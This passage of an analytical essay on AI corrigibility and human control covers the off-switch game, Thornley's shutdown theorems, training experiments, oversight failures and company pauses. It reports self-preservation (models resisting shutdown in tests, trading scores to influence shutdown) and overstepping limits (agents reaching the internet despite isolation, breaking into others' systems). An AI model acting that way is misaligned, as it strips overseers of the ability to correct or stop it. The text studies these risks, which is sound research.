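This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4. So this rather unsure robot will put up with a supervisor who is wrong nearly four times in ten. Now suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so deferring stops paying at an error rate of just 0.05. In general, a robot that thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least a half, gains by deferring only while

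e < 1 − p

or in other words, while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot takes itself to be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler has no idea, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible. An adult supervising a very capable AI might be in the toddler's position. 1 − p falls as the machine learns more, and e probably rises as its plans become harder to follow.

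A supervisor who loses control of a robot can still be better off by her own standards if the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one −10 and a blocked one 0. If the robot is right 95 per cent of the time and its supervisor errs 10 per cent of the time, overriding her yields 9 on average and deferring yields 8.5. The dangerous robot is one that is 95 per cent sure when it should be 60 per cent sure. With the same supervisor, acting would be worth only 2 and deferring 5, but the robot would still calculate 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it would act.

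Making every robot very unsure of itself wouldn't solve this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that adding more doubt than the evidence warrants makes a robot less valuable, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The constant error rate is also a simplification. In their own model, a fallible human errs mostly when little is at stake, which would make deferring more attractive in grave cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error.

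### Russell's proposal and its critics

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, has built a general proposal on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he objects to what he calls the standard model, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the means. He thinks this model is unsuitable for capable machines because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes instead a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Under certain assumptions, such a machine would let people switch it off and would avoid changing things whose value it didn't know.

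Russell's machine would have plenty of operational autonomy but no goals of its own. It would treat a recall as evidence that it had misjudged something, roughly as a good employee would.

Critics reply that the machine defers only while it has something to learn. Once it has learned all it can from human behaviour, it has no further reason to let anyone press the button. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. This wouldn't matter if the machine had learned the right lesson, but a mistake in how it interprets behaviour could remain no matter how much evidence it gathers. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that maximises people's internal satisfaction and is uncertain only about what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. Ryan Carey gave more formal examples in 2018, in which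 a programmer's error in describing the possible preferences removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it wanted to know, and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve human preferences, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Russell lists other open problems, including how a machine should weigh the interests of several people and how to keep it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

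These objections don't refute the proposal, but they limit its use. It explains why a machine with good aims and real doubts would accept correction, but people will need the switch most when a machine has bad aims or lacks those doubts.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has looked for a safeguard that would work even if an AI's aims were bad. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why such an agent is hard to design.

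According to one theorem, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, ranks its options consistently, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

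An agent could avoid this by having no preference either way, but another theorem implies that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may live a short or long time, can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either case, and prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4, it must prefer a long life with 5 facts to a short life with 3. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 pairs of short and long lives, at most 6 are ties, so in at least 30 the agent prefers one life to the other, and the button could affect which one it gets.

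His remaining theorem is about patience. Any useful agent will sometimes accept less now for more later. Thornley proves that such an agent will also sometimes accept less now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so.

The theorems depend on their conditions, so Thornley looks for a solution by considering which conditions an agent could violate. He doubts that anyone could be confident that an agent trained to dislike tampering would dislike it strongly and generally enough. He would rather give up completeness, the condition that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often violate it. Someone may have no preference between becoming a surgeon and becoming a violinist, and still have none after the hospital offers her another £100. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100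 would have made her prefer surgery.

Thornley wants agents to have gaps of this kind between lives of different lengths. His agent would prefer 5 facts to 4 if shutdown came at the same time in both cases, but it would have no preference between any short life and any long one. He argues that, given some further conditions, it would never accept a result that was worse for some lengths and better for none just to change its chances of a longer life. If jamming the receiver drains the battery and makes deliveries slightly worse whenever shutdown comes, the drone won't jam it. (The argument doesn't settle what a drone would do if it could jam its receiver at no cost at all.)

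### Tests on trained agents

After a first test with simple agents in small grid worlds, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested the idea on four fairly small language models. In training, a model might read that it could shut down after 50,000 steps and write an analysis scoring 3 or 5, or shut down after 100,000 steps and write one scoring 7 or 9. The more often it had chosen a run length, the smaller its reward for choosing that length again. It therefore did best by choosing between lengths at random and always writing the better analysis for the length it chose. The models learned this fairly well and applied it to new kinds of task.

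A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to make early shutdown less likely. In one example, a model summarising a legal case has a 65 per cent chance of early shutdown, which would give it a score of 3, and a 35 per cent chance of late shutdown, which would give it a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of late shutdown to 75 per cent, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers its score whether shutdown comes early or late, so an agent of Thornley's kind would decline. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a model accepted lower scores to influence shutdown.

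| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | After Thornley's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5 | 87.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7 | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4 | 86.1 | 66.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4 | 94.4 | 75.4 |

These figures come from the summary of *Towards shutdownable agents* that Cullen and colleagues corrected on 7 October 2026. They had found that the order of the options partly explained some of their earlier results.

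The training made every model less likely to give something up to influence shutdown, but each still did so in roughly two-thirds of its answers or more. When the gain from doing so was small, the figures after Thornley's training fell to between 45 and 73 per cent. This is early evidence that the method has some effect, but it does not produce an agent that never resists. The models were also choosing between written options, which may not reliably predict whether an agent would jam a real receiver.

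### Is the cure worth its price?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as serious as Thornley's theorems suggest. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. The theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a new reason to comply, and an urgent request is also a sign that something may be about to go badly wrong.

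Thornley could answer that his proposal is for agents that don't care enough about people's wishes. Thorstad thinks an imperfectly aligned agent is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He notes that his dog often disobeys him but won't eat him. Like his objection to the power-seeking theorems, this argument works better against the claim that AI would cause a catastrophe than against the claim that it would escape control.

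Thorstad also objects that an agent with no preference between long and short lives won't reliably extend its work, even when everybody would benefit. In a simple game, an ordinary agent presses a button that delays shutdown so that it can collect more coins. Thornley's agent presses it about half the time, and would do the same if the delay let it collect a thousand coins. In the grid-world tests, agents with Thornley's training scored 11 to 17 per cent higher than ordinary ones on "usefulness", but that measure compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the time it ended up with. Thornley argues that such agents can also be useful in the everyday sense. Cullen and colleagues say they still have to test this.

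*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a further problem. The agent judges its plans separately for each length of life, so it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The paper proposes an alternative that can start from any goal. An agent built this way acts as if it could refuse a shutdown request without penalty, so it gains nothing by preventing one, but it accepts the request when it comes.

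Clear instructions may reduce a system's resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reviews Palisade Research's later shutdown tests on 13 models, in which the three most capable resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had not been told to allow shutdown. A simple request to comply cut this to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2 per cent. These results are encouraging, but people would have to foresee when such an instruction will be needed.

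Researchers are developing better tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which Thornley also worked on, takes recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks and inserts a shutdown request partway through. The agent can check that the request is genuine before it decides whether to stop. Developers could use such tests to screen agents before release and to find out whether agents resist shutdown outside scenarios written to provoke resistance.

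### Would the willingness to stop survive?

A machine that accepts correction when it is released may stop doing so after further training or after rewriting part of itself. Russell's machine is vulnerable because it becomes less uncertain as it learns, and Thornley's is vulnerable to ordinary training. On a scale where 1 means choosing between lengths as if by tossing a coin, Qwen3-14B scored 0.23 before any extra training and 0.03 after ordinary training. A company that trained a model to be neutral about shutdown and then kept rewarding it for results would risk weakening that neutrality.

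Neutrality also doesn't guarantee anything about the other systems an agent might build. In the comments on *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal admits this but gives two reasons for hope. The easiest way for an agent to make a helper is to copy itself, and the copy would be neutral too. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to keep its helpers secret, so people would probably notice them.

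*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that repeated interruptions need not distort what a learning algorithm learns, though this is guaranteed only for certain algorithms and only in the long run. It also describes a more hopeful idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility self-sustaining. A roughly corrigible system would help its makers find and fix the ways in which it wasn't corrigible, so small errors would shrink. If the idea is right, engineers need only make a system fairly close to corrigible. Nobody has shown how close it must be, or that the errors would also shrink in a system much more capable than its makers.

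Full autonomy makes correction harder, because an agent that can revise its ultimate ends can also revise its willingness to stop. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that a very capable agent might come to endorse corrigibility through its own reasoning, because it sees that it needs people's trust. Full autonomy would then be compatible with accepting correction, but people would keep control only as long as the agent still saw reason to accept it.

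### Building less autonomy

Engineers could instead avoid building AI that might have a reason to resist correction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a realistic estimate of how uncertain each answer is. For example, it might estimate the chance that a new drug is toxic, but it wouldn't order the chemicals to make the drug.

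Such a system could do almost none of the work that people buy agents to do. It could still be very useful for research, and Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Adding an agent restores much of the usefulness but also some of the danger, because the agent might look for actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

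A system without goals may also be easy to turn into an agent. Anyone with access could do so by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some result, carrying out the answer and reporting back what happened. A crude version would take only a few lines of code. Whether a Scientist AI stays harmless therefore depends on who has access to it as well as on how it works.

A milder option is to choose how much autonomy to allow for each task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role. In order of increasing agent autonomy, the user can be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver whom it asks only for permission at risky points, or an observer who can watch and press an emergency stop. A hospital might make a doctor the approver for prescriptions but only an observer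 for appointment letters.

The main drawback is the demand on human time. An approver who must sign off 400 actions a day will be slow or will start approving by reflex, and, as in the off-switch game, her approval is worth little if her error rate is high. The levels survive retraining better than a trained disposition does because they depend largely on permissions and software outside the model, but an agent can sometimes get around those. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation during the ExploitGym tests, but they reached the internet anyway, in effect working at the observer level with hardly anyone observing.

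In the 2025 paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code without human constraint. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level and that nobody should build the highest. They give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people checked other warning systems rather than retaliating immediately.

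They use "fully autonomous" to mean the highest degree of operational autonomy, so their ban could cover a system that doesn't choose any of its own goals. The argument is strongest for cases like the missile alarm, where a mistake is irreversible and a person has time to check. It is weaker where people are slower or less reliable than the machine, as in the case of the toddler in the car. It is also hard to tell in practice which systems are fully autonomous. Coding agents routinely write and run their own programs in 2026, usually within some limits, and whether an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on how well those limits hold.

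Of all these proposals, a ban on the top level of autonomy would require the least new research, since engineers already know how to build systems that wait for permission. Companies would find it much harder to accept, because they would have to give up whatever their competitors could earn with systems that don't wait.

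## Would people give up control even of systems that obey them?

Even if engineers made every AI system stop when its owner told it to, people could still lose control by leaving more and more decisions to these systems, until nobody understood enough, or had enough influence, to change the result. This could happen without any machine seeking power or resisting anyone. On this view, people hand over control because they benefit from doing so, and "inevitable" means certain given how people will actually behave. The machines would still obey their owners, so people would mainly lose control of things they care about, such as their livelihoods and governments.

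### Why societies serve the people in them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a detailed version of this argument. They ask why economies, states and cultures give people as much of what they want as they do. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more, which is that the systems have always needed people to do the work and the thinking. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

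1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them and partly because they depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. A system that drifts away from human interests can pull the others with it.
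6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying a cup of coffee, which is possible because farmers, drivers and baristas work for money and the buyer has also earned money by doing something useful. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour is about 60 per cent. If AI did nearly all the useful work, most of that pay would stop reaching people unless somebody redistributed it, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. People might not get much warning from changes in wages. In one path that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before machines have taken over all of those tasks.

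The answer depends on whether AI will be able to do all valuable work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be able to do that other work too. If some valuable work always needed a person, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this dependence made rulers more responsive, since a state that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has reason to offer schools and political rights. They contrast this with "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be in much the same position. Corrigibility makes this problem worse,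 because a perfectly obedient robot would follow an order to fire on a crowd that a human soldier might refuse.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas used to need people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it only harmed people.

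Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another can make people more dependent on a system where their influence is weakening for the same reason. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everybody an income. This would solve the economic problem, but citizens would rely more heavily on a state that no longer needed them.

People could become richer than they are today while controlling less and less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it with the situation of the Indigenous cultures of North America, which in some ways are more productive and connected than ever but have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues don't say that either outcome is inevitable. They think people can still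 intervene, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

### Selection among competing systems

Most people would presumably object to a plan to give up control of AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a reason why it might happen without a plan. Natural selection requires only variation, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread, so it can act on things that aren't alive. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers try many designs, base new models on old ones and keep what succeeds. Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour systems that take over human roles and promote their own spread, and that this could end in human extinction.

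How fast selection works depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose companies that check their AI systems' decisions grow by 10 per cent a year, and companies that don't check grow by 15 per cent. If the second group starts with 1 per cent of the market, its size relative to the first group after n years is

(1/99) × (1.15/1.10)ⁿ

The second group overtakes the first after about 103 years. If it grows by 50 per cent a year instead, it needs only about 15 years. A small growth advantage would leave people decades to notice and respond, but a large one might not.

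Selection also favours whatever spreads under the rules in force, and people can change the rules. If fines and lawsuits cost companies that don't check their AI systems more than they gain by not checking, the companies that check will grow faster. People have also used selection to produce obedience, as when they bred dogs from wolves, and customers who return disobedient AI systems would be doing something similar. Hendrycks could answer that dog breeders can see which puppies bite, while AI developers may end up selecting systems that only appear obedient. His argument supports the claim that people would face strong pressure to give up control and would have to keep resisting it, but it doesn't establish that they will fail.

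### Would the owners still be in charge?

Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion seems to leave out the owners of the AI systems. If every system does what its human owner wants, its work serves that person's ends. People as a whole would not have lost control, though most of them might have lost it to a few.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the owners of AI systems to lose control as well, because the systems will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for anyone to oversee closely. An owner who insists on understanding everything will lose business to one who doesn't. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument about the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

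The aristocrats' loss of power is a good warning to anyone who expects today's shareholdings to protect them forever. But they lost it to other people rather than to machines, so their case doesn't show that owners as a class would lose power. For that to happen, either power would have to pass to AI systems that nobody owned, or the owners would have to be unable to change course even though their machines obeyed them. Kulveit and colleagues mention the first possibility, which the law could presumably forbid.

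The second possibility is more realistic. An owner might have an AI run her chemical company for maximum profit, then learn that its best factory is poisoning a river and tell the AI to close it. The AI would close it the same day, but within a year a competitor with a dirtier factory could take her customers. She would have little control over whether the river is polluted, even though her AI obeys her completely. Factory owners had this problem long before AI, and governments often solved it by making every factory follow the same rules.

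A different objection is that being needed may not be what protects people. It is clearly not enough, since plantation owners in the American South depended entirely on enslaved workers and treated them brutally. It may not always be necessary either. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments spend heavily on them, and Norway has remained a democracy despite taking in large oil revenues since the 1970s.

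Defenders can reply that pensioners vote and have relatives who work, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens as workers, judges and police. No state has ever managed without people, so we can't know from history what such a state would do. But Norway suggests that citizens who secure their rights while a state still needs them may be able to keep those rights once it needs them less, which is a reason to make the rules for an automated economy early.

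### Does approving a decision amount to controlling it?

Many laws and company policies try to keep humans in control by requiring a person to approve an AI system's decisions. This works only if the person would reject a decision when there was good reason to. A signature is no better evidence of that than a weapons operator pressing a button by reflex.

Suppose an AI makes 500 decisions a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. An official has to approve every one. She has time to read one in ten properly, and she catches 80 per cent of the errors in those. The error rate after her approval is

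2% × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 1.84%

Of about ten errors a day, she stops fewer than one.

She could do much more with the same reading time if she instead read 50 decisions at random each day and could suspend the whole system when she found an error. She would have about a 55 per cent chance of catching an error on the first day and about a 98 per cent chance within five days. She would still have little control over any single decision, but she would have a good deal of control over whether the system stayed in use, which an approver who can only accept or reject individual cases does not have.

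Her 80 per cent is also generous, because people tend to trust machines too much. Psychologists call this "automation bias". People tend to follow an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it, or miss problems it doesn't flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some volunteers had a very reliable but imperfect aid, and others had only the instruments. The volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it failed to flag, and some followed its wrong advice even though the instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. A student in a simulator has less to lose than a pilot, so the effect may differ in size among trained staff.

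In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies assign them. He thought the policies could even do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and then blame that human when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. The main decision would then be made while people still have time to think about it.

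#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company as AI took over most of its programming. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use hadn't changed in the same months.

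The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times. Reviewing changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
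|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Since the total number of changes roughly tripled, the number without human review must have risen about ninefold, if the starting months are comparable. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

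Reviewers were still checking AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labelled ones also drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. An approval without comment may also mean that the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong. The main problem seems to have been that the amount of code grew faster than the time people had to read it.

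The company didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects and long-term maintenance problems. The figures on reviewing show a trend but don't prove that AI caused it. The data also come from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may have changed less.

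Like Chin and colleagues' delivery company, this one could be in control without checking every detail. Its managers could have slowed down or hired reviewers, but they would have needed to know they had a reason to, and from their chosen target they could see only that output was rising. Within a year, people had reduced supervision themselves while trying to meet an unrelated goal, without any AI system asking them to.

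### Can competitors stop?

Managers who notice the problem may still think that fixing it would hurt their company too much. A simple game shows why. Two companies each choose to develop AI either fast or slowly with careful checks. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one company, and the same values apply to the other with the roles reversed.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
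|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 3 | 1 |
| Go fast | 4 | 2 |

Each company gets 1 more by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 2, although both would have got 3 by going slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they say that competition makes loss of control inevitable. A fine of 2 for going fast would change the bottom row to 2 and 0, making it better to go slowly whatever the rival did.

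In February 2026, competition appeared to weaken one AI company's safety commitment. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

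*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that automated AI research might push progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask for an immediate one.

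Companies nevertheless began to halt some training and testing voluntarily after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, then restarted it. At the end of the month Anthropic said that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

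In September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its defences, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It tested the new defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out, so even during the pause it left part of the checking to AI. METR and Redwood Research later said they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

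Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at the end of September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, the longest delay it has announced. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that he described his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, adds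 that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse, and that Google released four new Gemini models in the same period.

#### What the pauses are evidence of

The strictest form of the claim that competitors can't stop is false, since two of the leading companies stopped valuable work several times in four months. Stopping did not obviously ruin either company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the November announcement, though one morning's prices are weak evidence.

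A weaker form of the claim holds up fairly well. The pauses with a known end lasted days or weeks, the companies that chose them also decided when to end them, and at least one rival kept releasing models. Most pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when stopping may have been in the company's own interest. Anthropic's delay also fits its February policy, because Anthropic was arguably ahead by then. A leader can delay for six weeks more easily than a company in third place can, and a rival may not delay in return.

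The pauses also tested only one part of the argument that people will hand over control. They delayed more capable systems but didn't return any work from existing systems to people. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's own systems. A company could delay every new model by six weeks while continuing to replace its human reviewers.

One of Anthropic's measures does address the handover. The company now bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, so that people have time to study it. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company, including his own, to wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long. If he is right about what safety needs, the difference is a rough measure of how much competition shortens the time people have to study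 a new model.

#### The race with China

The usual argument that nobody can slow down is that even if a law bound every American company, Chinese ones could ignore it. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, doubt that, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have weaker ones to learn from or steal if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. It concludes that limits on American companies would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

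These estimates come from people who mostly favour slowing down. A follower also gets less help as it catches up, and would get none if it overtook the leader. Still, by this argument, a slowdown would not make a Chinese win certain, and the outcome would depend on how long the slowdown lasted. An 11-day pause or a 90-day waiting period would use up far less of a six-month lead than a two-year stop.

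### Who gains from calling it inevitable?

Amodei still rejects a full pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. It also reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause by America alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included everybody. A pause may be infeasible because nobody could arrange one or because nobody has tried very hard yet, and the race is inevitable only in the first case.

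Some critics think such talk mainly serves the people who engage in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that new technology tends to go where the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, instead complains that strict rules would let established companies shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports.

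Nearly every claim in this dispute suits somebody, but that doesn't make the claims false. A company can excuse taking part in the race by saying that it will happen anyway, or by taking the opposite view, that careful builders can make the risks very small. Amodei defends the second view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and thezvi regards it as the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy. The payoffs in the game are better evidence than anyone's motives, but outsiders have to guess at them.

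The claim can also help to make itself true. Suppose that going fast alone is worth only 2.5 instead of 4, because the company that gets ahead also runs most of the risk of an accident. Each company now does best by doing whatever its rival does. If p is the chance that the rival goes slowly, the two choices are worth

going slowly: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

going fast: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Going slowly is better if p is above two thirds. Two companies that believe a race is inevitable will both race, and each will see its belief confirmed. The same companies, with the same interests, would both go slowly if they trusted each other enough. In the original game, talk makes no difference, because going fast is better at every value of p and only something like the fine will change that.

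Nobody knows which game better describes the AI companies, and it may differ between them. If it is the second, a way to see what rivals are doing could be enough. Several proposals from the autumn would help provide one. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared measure of model capability and a limit that no company would pass until it could monitor its models well enough. He named no first limit, and no company had bound itself to one. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with roughly an employee's access. By December, thezvi thought they had kept that promise only in part, because full access would expose trade secrets each company wants to keep from the other.

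## Is control over one's own life an illusion?

Nobody can lose control that they never had. Some people think this is true of everyone, because control over one's own life is an illusion. They may mean any of three things:

- people overestimate how much they influence what happens to them;
- conscious decisions don't cause people's actions;
- nobody is the ultimate source of their own character, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

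These claims need separate evidence. A gambler who thinks blowing on his dice affects the roll is wrong, but he may still have consciously decided to blow on them. Someone else might know exactly how much influence she has without having chosen her own character.

### Do people overestimate their influence?

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the "illusion of control" in 1975. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card showing a football player. Langer let 27 people choose their card and gave 26 others a card matching one that somebody had chosen. Shortly before the draw, she asked each person what price they would sell for. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96. The prize was the $53 that the tickets had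 brought in, so each ticket was worth $1 on average.

Langer defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds warrant, but in this experiment she measured prices. A man might refuse to sell a card because he likes the player on it, or because he would regret selling it if it won. In another experiment, some people learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over several days, and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 per cent kept the old ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The gradual group was also more confident of winning, which is better evidence of an illusion than a high price.

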